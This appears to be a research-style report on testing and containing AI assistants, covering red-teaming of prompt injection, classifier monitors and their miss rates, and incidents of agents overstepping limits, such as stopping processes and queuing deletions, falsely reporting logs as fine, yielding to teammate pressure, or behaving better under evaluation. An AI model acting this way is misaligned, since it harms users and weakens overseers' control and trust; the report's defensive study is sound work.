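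The same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

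Developers usually repair each flaw they find, so a program should improve during testing. Butler and Finelli considered whether these repairs shorten the testing needed. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. They extended the trend and estimated that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

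According to Littlewood and Strigini, fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly because frequent faults show up first, leaving faults that are rarer and harder to find. In the command and control system they studied, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, perhaps a worse one.

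They also worked out what to expect from a program that has never failed. If an observer starts with no opinion about its reliability, and it runs for *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will last another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one and a 10 per cent chance of running another 9,000. Other evidence, such as a simple design or a good record with similar products, can justify more confidence. But someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 must more or less have that much confidence before the test starts.

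Adding a second program to check the first helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this is because some inputs are harder than others for every program. Suppose 2 per cent of attacks are hard, and each program independently misses half of those and no others. Each program then misses 1 per cent of all attacks, and multiplying those rates predicts that both will miss 0.01 per cent. In fact, both miss 0.5 per cent, which is 50 times as many. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents running the same model often failed together, so a second copy of a model may be a particularly poor check.

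Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but run quickly in tests. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the aviation standard takes about 1.3 years. AI assistants are closer to this case than flight controls are. A person may make only 20 requests a day, while a developer can run thousands of copies in parallel. At ten cents a trial, three million trials would cost $300,000, which a large developer can afford.

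Judging the trials may be harder than running them. A person or program must decide whether the assistant behaved properly in each one, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. The trials must also resemble real use, with each kind of request as common in the test as in practice. For an assistant that reads mail from strangers, that mix depends on what the strangers decide to send.

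### What a long driving record can show

In 2016, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, examined whether test-driving could show that driverless cars were safe. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. This calculation again uses the rule of three, with each mile counted as a trial.

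Waymo's robotaxis have now driven about that far. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
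| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row represents about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. If the two were equally dangerous, chance would almost never produce a gap this large. Because the row combines deaths with serious injuries, it doesn't settle RAND's question about deaths alone. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so a fleet needs fewer miles to show a difference in the combined rate.

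Waymo compiled these figures itself, but it did so from crash reports it must file with the federal road-safety agency, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

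The record has limits even for cars. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and the cities have little snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Before releasing a new version of its software, Waymo decides whether it is safe enough using a safety case, a structured argument supported by test results. It uses the crash data only afterward, to check whether such decisions were sound. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, similarly treats driving experience as adding to the confidence already earned by careful design, but it warns that people claim great safety on far too little evidence.

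This kind of record is much less useful for an assistant that attackers can reach. Other drivers may be careless, but few of them want a crash, so a situation that confuses the car once in 100 million miles will probably stay rare. An attacker who found an email that confuses the assistant would send it on purpose, however rare such emails had been in years of ordinary use. A long record may also encourage people to trust the assistant with more money, which gives attackers a better reason to look for such an email.

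Crashes are also easier to count than leaks, because a deployed airbag is hard to miss, while the user in the courier example had no reason to suspect a leak. The driving record is a better model for overreach than for leaks, because overreach, such as the cancelled dentist's appointment, arises from ordinary requests and the user often finds out about it.

### Whether reliability rises with capability

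Rabanser and colleagues studied ordinary failures like these, without attackers. They first published their results in February 2026. The later conference version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

The models worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and combine several steps. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer-service representative, talks to simulated customers, and changes bookings or issues refunds. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

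They used twelve measures, grouped under four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the results, the actions, their order and the cost | Results varied in all models. Agents chose similar kinds of action but in different orders, and costs varied widely |
| Robustness | Reworded each request five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed data formats | Most models coped well with faults and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
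| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was | Stated confidence came closer to the actual success rate. On GAIA, agents became no better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | The newest models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation |

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved much more than overall reliability, which rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can do the same task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one.

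An agent can look capable and still be hard to rely on. If it has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it will succeed in all five only 59 per cent of the time. Someone who wants one good draft can run the agent again, but an airline needs every refund to be correct the first time.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy alone doesn't show how predictable current agents' failures are, because these agents are well short of perfect on realistic tasks. They are replying to the objection that agents will become reliable as models improve, without separate work on reliability, since an agent that always succeeds is also consistent. They accept this for a perfect agent.

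The study doesn't include models released since the summer. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in September found far fewer unintended outcomes than with its predecessor, which fits the improvement in safety that Rabanser and colleagues saw. But an average over many tasks doesn't show whether the agent would do the same thing if it repeated a task, so those results leave open whether consistency has caught up.

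The study had only 26 airline tasks, too few to reveal much about rare failures. If a model broke no rules in five runs of each task, it would have 130 clean runs, and the upper bound on its failure rate would be 2.3 per cent. If the five runs of a task are nearly identical, the bound is nearer 11 per cent. The study also used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark, and another set might change the results.

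### Thousands of attacks, a few tricks

Developers often cite the number of attacks their red teams have found. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of attacks makes a better defence. The researchers ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against small open models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33 per cent and produced 4,282.

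The researchers then retrained the models on each collection, using either reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker, or imitation of correct actions. Afterwards they tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 different tasks. The table shows how many tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

| Model and retraining method | After training on RL-Hammer's attacks | After training on PISmith's attacks |
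|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four settings. But two of those differences were only one or two tasks, and even the third, 19 against 11, could be partly luck. Zorz (2026) also notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model. The results are good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a stronger defence, but only weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

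He and colleagues think the attackers kept reusing a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to changes in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could pass such a check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, then reduced the descriptions to a list of basic techniques. They scored how well the list accounted for attacks from a separate collection, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If an attacker keeps discovering useful techniques, the score should rise as its collection of successful attacks grows. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, and PISmith's stopped improving early.

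The paper's own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for successful attacks that the list can't yet explain. Its scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77. Attackers with about 250 attempts each succeeded on at most 10 per cent of the same 40 tasks against agents trained with the full system, which also changes how the defender learns. The retrained Qwen model completed 65 per cent of ordinary tasks, up from 62 per cent before training. A language model did the scoring, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but the method measures variety far better than a count of successful attacks does.

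### Tests that stay the same

A fixed test loses value as developers use it. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of an agent on the same 100 tasks, and each version would succeed 90 per cent of the time in the long run. The best of them will probably score about 95 by luck, and the developer is likely to release and advertise that version. Models may also find the answers online. Fixed lists of attacks have the same weakness, as *The Attacker Moves Second* showed.

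A test's answer key can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were more accurate on the 26 sound airline tasks than on the full set of 50, and that the agents' confidence matched their results better on the sound tasks. An agent that solves a task correctly and says so looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The researchers recommend repeating tests at intervals and using tests that generate new versions of each task, with renamed fields, different response formats and occasional tool failures.

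A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested, and using fresh tasks doesn't solve this problem. GPT-6 Astra might do this, since it occasionally writes remarks about being evaluated. If it does, three million trials would precisely measure only how it behaves under test, so testers also need to check samples of ordinary use.

### What a buyer or regulator should ask for

The failure rate a buyer can accept depends on how they will use the assistant. An office of 200 people who each make 20 requests a day produces about a million requests in a working year. If the office can tolerate one serious leak a year, it needs a failure rate of about one in a million. A vendor with 30,000 trials without a serious leak can support an upper bound of only one in 10,000, which would allow up to 100 leaks a year. The true number may be far lower, but the vendor hasn't shown that.

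Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which the claim holds, and evidence from the exact system being offered. That evidence may no longer apply after the developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools, so someone must repeat the affected tests.

| Claim | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| "It passed all our tests" | The number of trials, how many were truly different, who chose them, and the upper bound they support |
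| "It blocks 99 per cent of attacks" | Success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts by attackers who know the defence, and what those attempts cost |
| "We trained it on thousands of attacks" | The number of distinct techniques, whether recent searches found new ones, and results against another team's attacks |
| "It completes 95 per cent of tasks" | Results from repeated runs and reworded requests, with the most harmful failures listed separately |
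| "We have had only three incidents" | The number of tasks or tool calls in the same period, and how the company looked for incidents |
| "We tested it last year" | A list of everything that has changed since, and the results of the repeated tests |

The amount of evidence needed that an assistant is reliable should depend on how much it does alone. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks may be useful if someone reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to unsupervised work.

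Comparing the flaws found by two separate red teams can also help estimate how many remain, a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its own 15 are probably about half of the total, which suggests 30 flaws, of which the teams have found 25. If they had only three in common, the estimate would be 100, with 68 still to find. Teams that use similar tools tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low, so a buyer should want the second team to work differently from the first.

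Regulators can require information that a single buyer can't get. American rules require driverless-car companies to report every crash that involves an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and Waymo publishes its mileage. A similar rule for assistants could require developers to report serious unauthorised actions and how many tasks each version completed. Outside researchers could then calculate failure rates for ordinary use and see whether they rose with a new version.

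## Ways of building and running an assistant that keep its failures small

Testers need about three million trials without a wrong payment to show that an assistant pays the wrong person less than once in a million requests, but an engineer can show that it can't pay out more than €100 a day just by checking the payment software. When each failure costs little, people can accept a failure rate that tests can establish. An assistant that makes 10,000 payments a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong will make ten wrong payments, which cost at most €500 in total if no payment can exceed €50.

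Supporters of all four views want limits of this kind, though they disagree about what should enforce them. David C wants them because some attack will eventually work. Willison wants ordinary code to enforce them, as in CaMeL. Vassilev's programme of constant testing also includes limiting the damage. AI developers increasingly let a second model decide which actions to stop. Critics who worry about the harm security measures cause ask how much legitimate work the limits will block or delay.

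### Access for one task at a time

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task needs. An assistant asked to summarise an inbox is given permission only to read mail, so it cannot forward the letter from the bank even if it reads the courier's hidden instruction.

Organisations often give an assistant much more access than its task needs, to save trouble. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In one of its scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to email, contracts and financial systems, and reviews the permissions only on the first day. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts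 and approves payments. The logs look normal because the agent had permission to do these things. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job ends, a permission check at every request, and a ban on agents changing their own permissions.

The difficulty is knowing in advance what a task needs. "Sort out my trip" might require the mailbox, the calendar, a browser and a bank card. If the software asks permission for each one, users soon loosen the rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half the active command-line users of the company's programming agent had written standing rules that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off altogether.

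### Approvals that people give without reading

Claude Code originally asked its users to approve each command that might do harm. They accepted 93 per cent of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to the company's later figures. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

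The testers were not risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Fatigue could explain the drop during a session, although people who click through quickly would also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the alternative, but a refusal rate this low would be hard to explain by the test conditions alone.

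People seem to pay more attention when asked to approve something larger. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it showed them, compared with 3 per cent of the individual commands. Some may have rejected a plan because they preferred a different one, but they must at least have looked at it. An assistant should therefore ask rarely and, when it does, show the details that matter, such as the recipient's address or the amount of money.

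The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to require approval for actions where an error would be serious or hard to reverse. They want designers or operators to decide which actions need approval, because an agent that makes this decision itself can choose not to ask. After the gym case, the Directorate told individuals to keep a person reviewing, approving and monitoring what their agents do. If people took this to mean approving every step, the test suggests that their approval would soon provide little protection.

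### A second model in place of the user

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed command, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Removing the web pages and files partly answers Willison's objection that an attacker can also write instructions for a screening model, because planted text no longer reaches the classifier directly.

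The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second rechecks whatever the first has flagged, using written reasoning.

| Stages in use | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | Real overreach missed, out of 52 cases | Invented data thefts missed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

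The second stage allows nearly all the harmless actions but also lets through more of the dangerous ones. Because there were only 52 cases of real overreach, the long-run miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Like the agent it checks, the classifier has trouble judging how much a request authorises. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for instance, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

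The classifier still did far better than the testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have blocked 943 commands and raised the share by about half a percentage point.

The evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work. Apollo Research, a British safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it.

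When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer one. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. At a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, a job with 1,000 checked actions would have about four needless blocks. Anthropic found that users of auto mode on business plans submitted about 25 per cent more code changes, though keen users may have adopted it first.

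Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. Someone who reads every prompt carefully might catch more than the classifier. But the classifier is clearly better than a person on their sixtieth prompt, which is the realistic comparison for most users.

### Undo, delays and caps

A user can recover a message that an assistant wrongly moved to the bin, but may not be able to undo sending one by mistake, because the recipient may already have read it. In *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, Kaffes, a systems researcher at Columbia University, points out that people may take hours or days to notice what an agent has done, and by then others may have acted on the error. Kaffes recommends recording what changed, when, which agent changed it and who relied on the result, and letting agents try actions in a simulation before they touch a real system.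 A company can simulate its own database, but Bird's agent had no copy of the gym's booking system to practise on.

Delaying some irreversible actions gives the user time to cancel them. Holding outgoing mail for ten minutes helps only if the user checks it in that time, and the summary in the courier example gave the user no reason to check. The mail software should therefore send its own notice of what is waiting, without using any text from the model.

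A cap limits how much an assistant can do before someone notices. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 running units of software and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode caught this, but a cap of 20 deletions an hour would also have contained it, without requiring anyone to understand what Claude was doing.

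Spending caps have gaps too. If one email fools 200 assistants that can each spend €100 a day, the attacker can take €20,000 a day. Attackers can also keep each payment too small for anyone to question. And a spending cap doesn't prevent leaks, since an assistant can send a whole bank letter in a single message.

### A design for mail and a calendar

The next table applies these practices to a personal assistant. The limits are examples, and ordinary software outside the model enforces all of them.

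| Tool | Access | Approval | Undo | Test before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The user's own mail and calendar. Password resets and bank letters stay hidden unless the user asks for them | None | None, so summaries appear as plain text without links or images that could carry data out | Plant instructions and fake secrets in messages, then look for the secrets in everything the assistant produces |
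| Draft | The drafts folder only | None | Delete the draft | Check whether private details from one conversation appear in a reply to another |
| Send | One message per request, to people already in the conversation or an address the user typed | Any new address or attachment, shown in full | Ten-minute hold, then none | Let attackers who know the rules try to get a secret out |
| Delete | Move up to 20 messages a day to the bin | More than 20 | Restore within 30 days | Give vague requests such as "clear out the old stuff", then check that every message can come back |
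| Book | Add events, and cancel only those the assistant created | Clashes, fees and anything that affects another person's booking | Cancel, where the provider allows it | Offer full classes, clashing appointments and tempting shortcuts |
| Pay | Saved payees only, up to €50 a payment and €100 a day | Every payment, with payee and amount | Hold until the next morning | Try changed bank details, split payments and false claims of approval |

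On Monday morning, the request for a summary opens only the first row. The courier's message can still distort the summary, but it can't make the assistant send anything or remove the dentist's appointment from the calendar.

A reply is harder to secure, because the assistant has to read a stranger's words and then write to that stranger. If it could also search the whole inbox, an instruction hidden in the stranger's message could make it include a letter from the user's bank in the reply. A rule limiting mail to people already in the conversation would not help, because the stranger is one of them. The software should therefore give the assistant only that conversation and, if necessary, a list of the user's free hours. The user can add another document by choosing it.

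These precautions take time. Suppose the user makes 20 requests a day and each takes a dozen tool calls. If approving a call takes five seconds, approving all of them would take 20 minutes a day. If the table's rules instead produce five questions a day and the user spends 15 seconds on each, the total is 75 seconds. The delays matter more than the questions. A message saying "I'm running five minutes late" is useless if it is held for ten minutes, unless the user releases it sooner, and the last cheap train ticket may sell out while a payment is held overnight.

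The assistant also becomes less useful. It can't tell the user whether a refund has arrived until they unlock the bank's messages, can't pay a new plumber and can't rearrange a day full of existing appointments. For some users, it will do little more than read and draft mail and occasionally book a table. A developer could loosen the restrictions one row at a time, starting with the actions that users nearly always approve and can easily undo.

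### Logs, monitors and old transcripts

Logs help people find failures that the other measures missed, if somebody can make sense of them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' logs are huge and repetitive, and that some tools act outside the part of the system that operators watch. They recommend keeping agents from writing to the logs and using several independent monitors. Microsoft adds that standard security monitoring misses signs such as unexpected behaviour after an update, and that privacy settings leave investigators with less to examine. An assistant's full log is also a second copy of the user's mailbox. Keeping a long-term record of actions and recipients, but deleting message texts after a few weeks, would reduce the risk from that copy but leave weaker evidence.

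Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts shows how much a company can overlook in records it already has. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 runs, missed a group of runs that had internet access. Staff found the group in August while collecting records for the outside evaluator METR, and one of the runs contained a break-in from January. Anthropic then widened the search to include training runs and the logs of sub-agents. It found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. The first pass looked for signs such as public web addresses, so this result is only weak evidence against harm that left no such signs.

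The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* notes that duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it, and that few developers could afford such a search. A monitor that works while the agent is running can stop harm as well as record it. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents, but it designed them after the incidents, so new kinds of failure will be a harder test.

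Monitoring can also fail because someone has turned it off. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting intended for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the record of flagged conversations. About 50,000 people had access. A daily test that sent a known bad request through every route and checked for an alarm would probably have exposed the gap within a day.

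### Agents that check less in a group

Many assistants now divide a job among several agents, for example one to read mail, one to book and one to pay. These agents may not catch one another's mistakes. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams of agents could behave less ethically than a single agent running the same model.

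Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the reason. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Meeting both goals was impossible because the test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so the agents' program would have to treat at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

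One experiment compared a single agent doing a whole job with a team in which a manager divided the job among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only one to five points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from its team's results on another task.

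Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients and to try to fix it, and adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to about four points. This fits what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. However, a language model labelled the behaviours, and this kind of adjustment can't prove that they caused the difference. The same explanation worked less well for the news task.

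Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks where safety and cost were bound to conflict, so other teams may need something different.

Their result also complicates the advice to keep agents within scope. The programmers often ignored a harmful result because it was outside their part of the job, as a developer who fears overreach would train them to do. An agent that stays in scope needs a permitted way to report problems outside it, and some agent or person must have the authority to act on the report.

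An assistant can also be more likely to give in when more teammates press it. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 never allowed a forbidden fourth attempt when one teammate asked for it, but when others joined in, they allowed it in up to 8 and 6 per cent of runs respectively. When models had to check the logs of 16 teammates, one wrongly reported that all was well in 6 per cent of runs, while two others checked every log.

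Delegation can also hide where an order came from. To a sub-agent, an instruction from the main agent looks like a request from the user. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks a task before the main agent hands it over, while it is still possible to see whether the user asked for it, and reviews the sub-agent's actions when the sub-agent returns its results.

### Official advice and staged release

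The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. A strict reading of this advice rules out the assistant in the table, because almost every inbox contains sensitive mail. An organisation could follow the advice by starting with a shared mailbox for room bookings.

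The agencies also recommend staged release, in which an agent gets more access and independence as its record improves and loses them after failures. Anthropic did something similar with auto mode. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a preview for one group of customers. In August 2026 auto mode became the default for several subscription plans, though large organisations still had to opt in.

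A trial without incidents can be misleading because attackers have little reason to attack an assistant that has no access to anything valuable. Each increase in access therefore needs its own tests, including attacks aimed at the new permission.

American guidance is at an earlier stage. NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). In May it held a workshop on incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as still to be clarified. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December. None of this is yet a standard against which a buyer could have an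 assistant certified.

The most practical American document so far is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026). It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include stating the limits of each task, restricting network access to an approved list, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit weak spots. The three agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. They also want companies to track near-misses, which could foreseeably have led to such an incident.

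Actions caused by prompt injection do not count as control incidents, because an attacker instructed them. A company's count could therefore include an agent that wiped a calendar on its own initiative, but not one that forwarded the bank's letter for the courier. A company that published only its control incidents would leave out the failures that attackers cause through prompt injection.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's approach leaves victims dangerously exposed. The ten practices do ask companies to coordinate with the people affected and accept reports from outsiders. But they are voluntary, and a victim who doesn't know that an agent was involved won't know whom to tell.

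### Who pays when an agent harms a stranger

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an older OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user who asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have trained the model better, the company running the assistant could have required approval, the user could have kept control of the money, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or company should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, and that agreed minimum practices would help show who had fallen short.

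The law covers only part of this. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and gives member states until 9 December 2026 to put the new rules into national law. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not show that its maker was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of private data, but not purely financial loss or a breach of privacy alone. A European in the position of the stranger at Bird's gym would probably receive no compensation under it.

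In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the chatbot on its website had given them wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. The decision helps customers who deal with a company's own assistant, but someone harmed by another person's assistant has no such relationship with its operator and would usually have to prove negligence.

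Srinivasan (2026) argues that the rules now being written for agents assume a single agent does the work, while many products pass tasks among agents from different companies. A stranger can't see that chain of agents and may be unable to prove which one failed. One remedy would be to make the company that runs the assistant pay first and let it recover the money from a supplier at fault. This would give the company a reason to keep good logs, but it would help little when an individual runs free software at home, as Bird did.

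Outside auditors could check whether companies follow their own rules, and the voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include working with independent auditors. Auditors will learn most if they can choose which transcripts to read, because a company's list of incidents contains only the ones it noticed.

### Data that would show less harm

Most published results show that a safeguard stops dangerous actions in a test. To find out whether it reduces harm in use, a developer could randomly assign users to two versions of an assistant, such as one that asks about every action and one with the limits in the table. Reviewers who don't know which version produced each sample would then check samples from both for leaks, wrong payments and harm to outsiders.

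Such a trial has to be large. If one version causes serious harm in two of every 10,000 tasks and the other in one, the developer would need about 235,000 tasks in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and more if a few users account for most of the harm. A large developer could collect these in days, but an office making a million requests a year would need nearly six months.

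The developer should keep users who switch off the safeguards in their original group when comparing results. Otherwise, safeguards that annoy half their users into switching them off would be judged only on the other half, and would look better than they are. The trial should also record the money lost, the legitimate tasks blocked or abandoned, and how long people took to notice each mistake. If they usually take three hours to notice a wrongly sent message, a ten-minute hold on outgoing messages is too short.

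The software could measure users' attention by occasionally showing them a fake dangerous request that has no effect, as Anthropic's test did, and recording how many refuse it. Safer assistants might do more harm in total because people trust them with more work, so the developer should report harm per user as well as per task.
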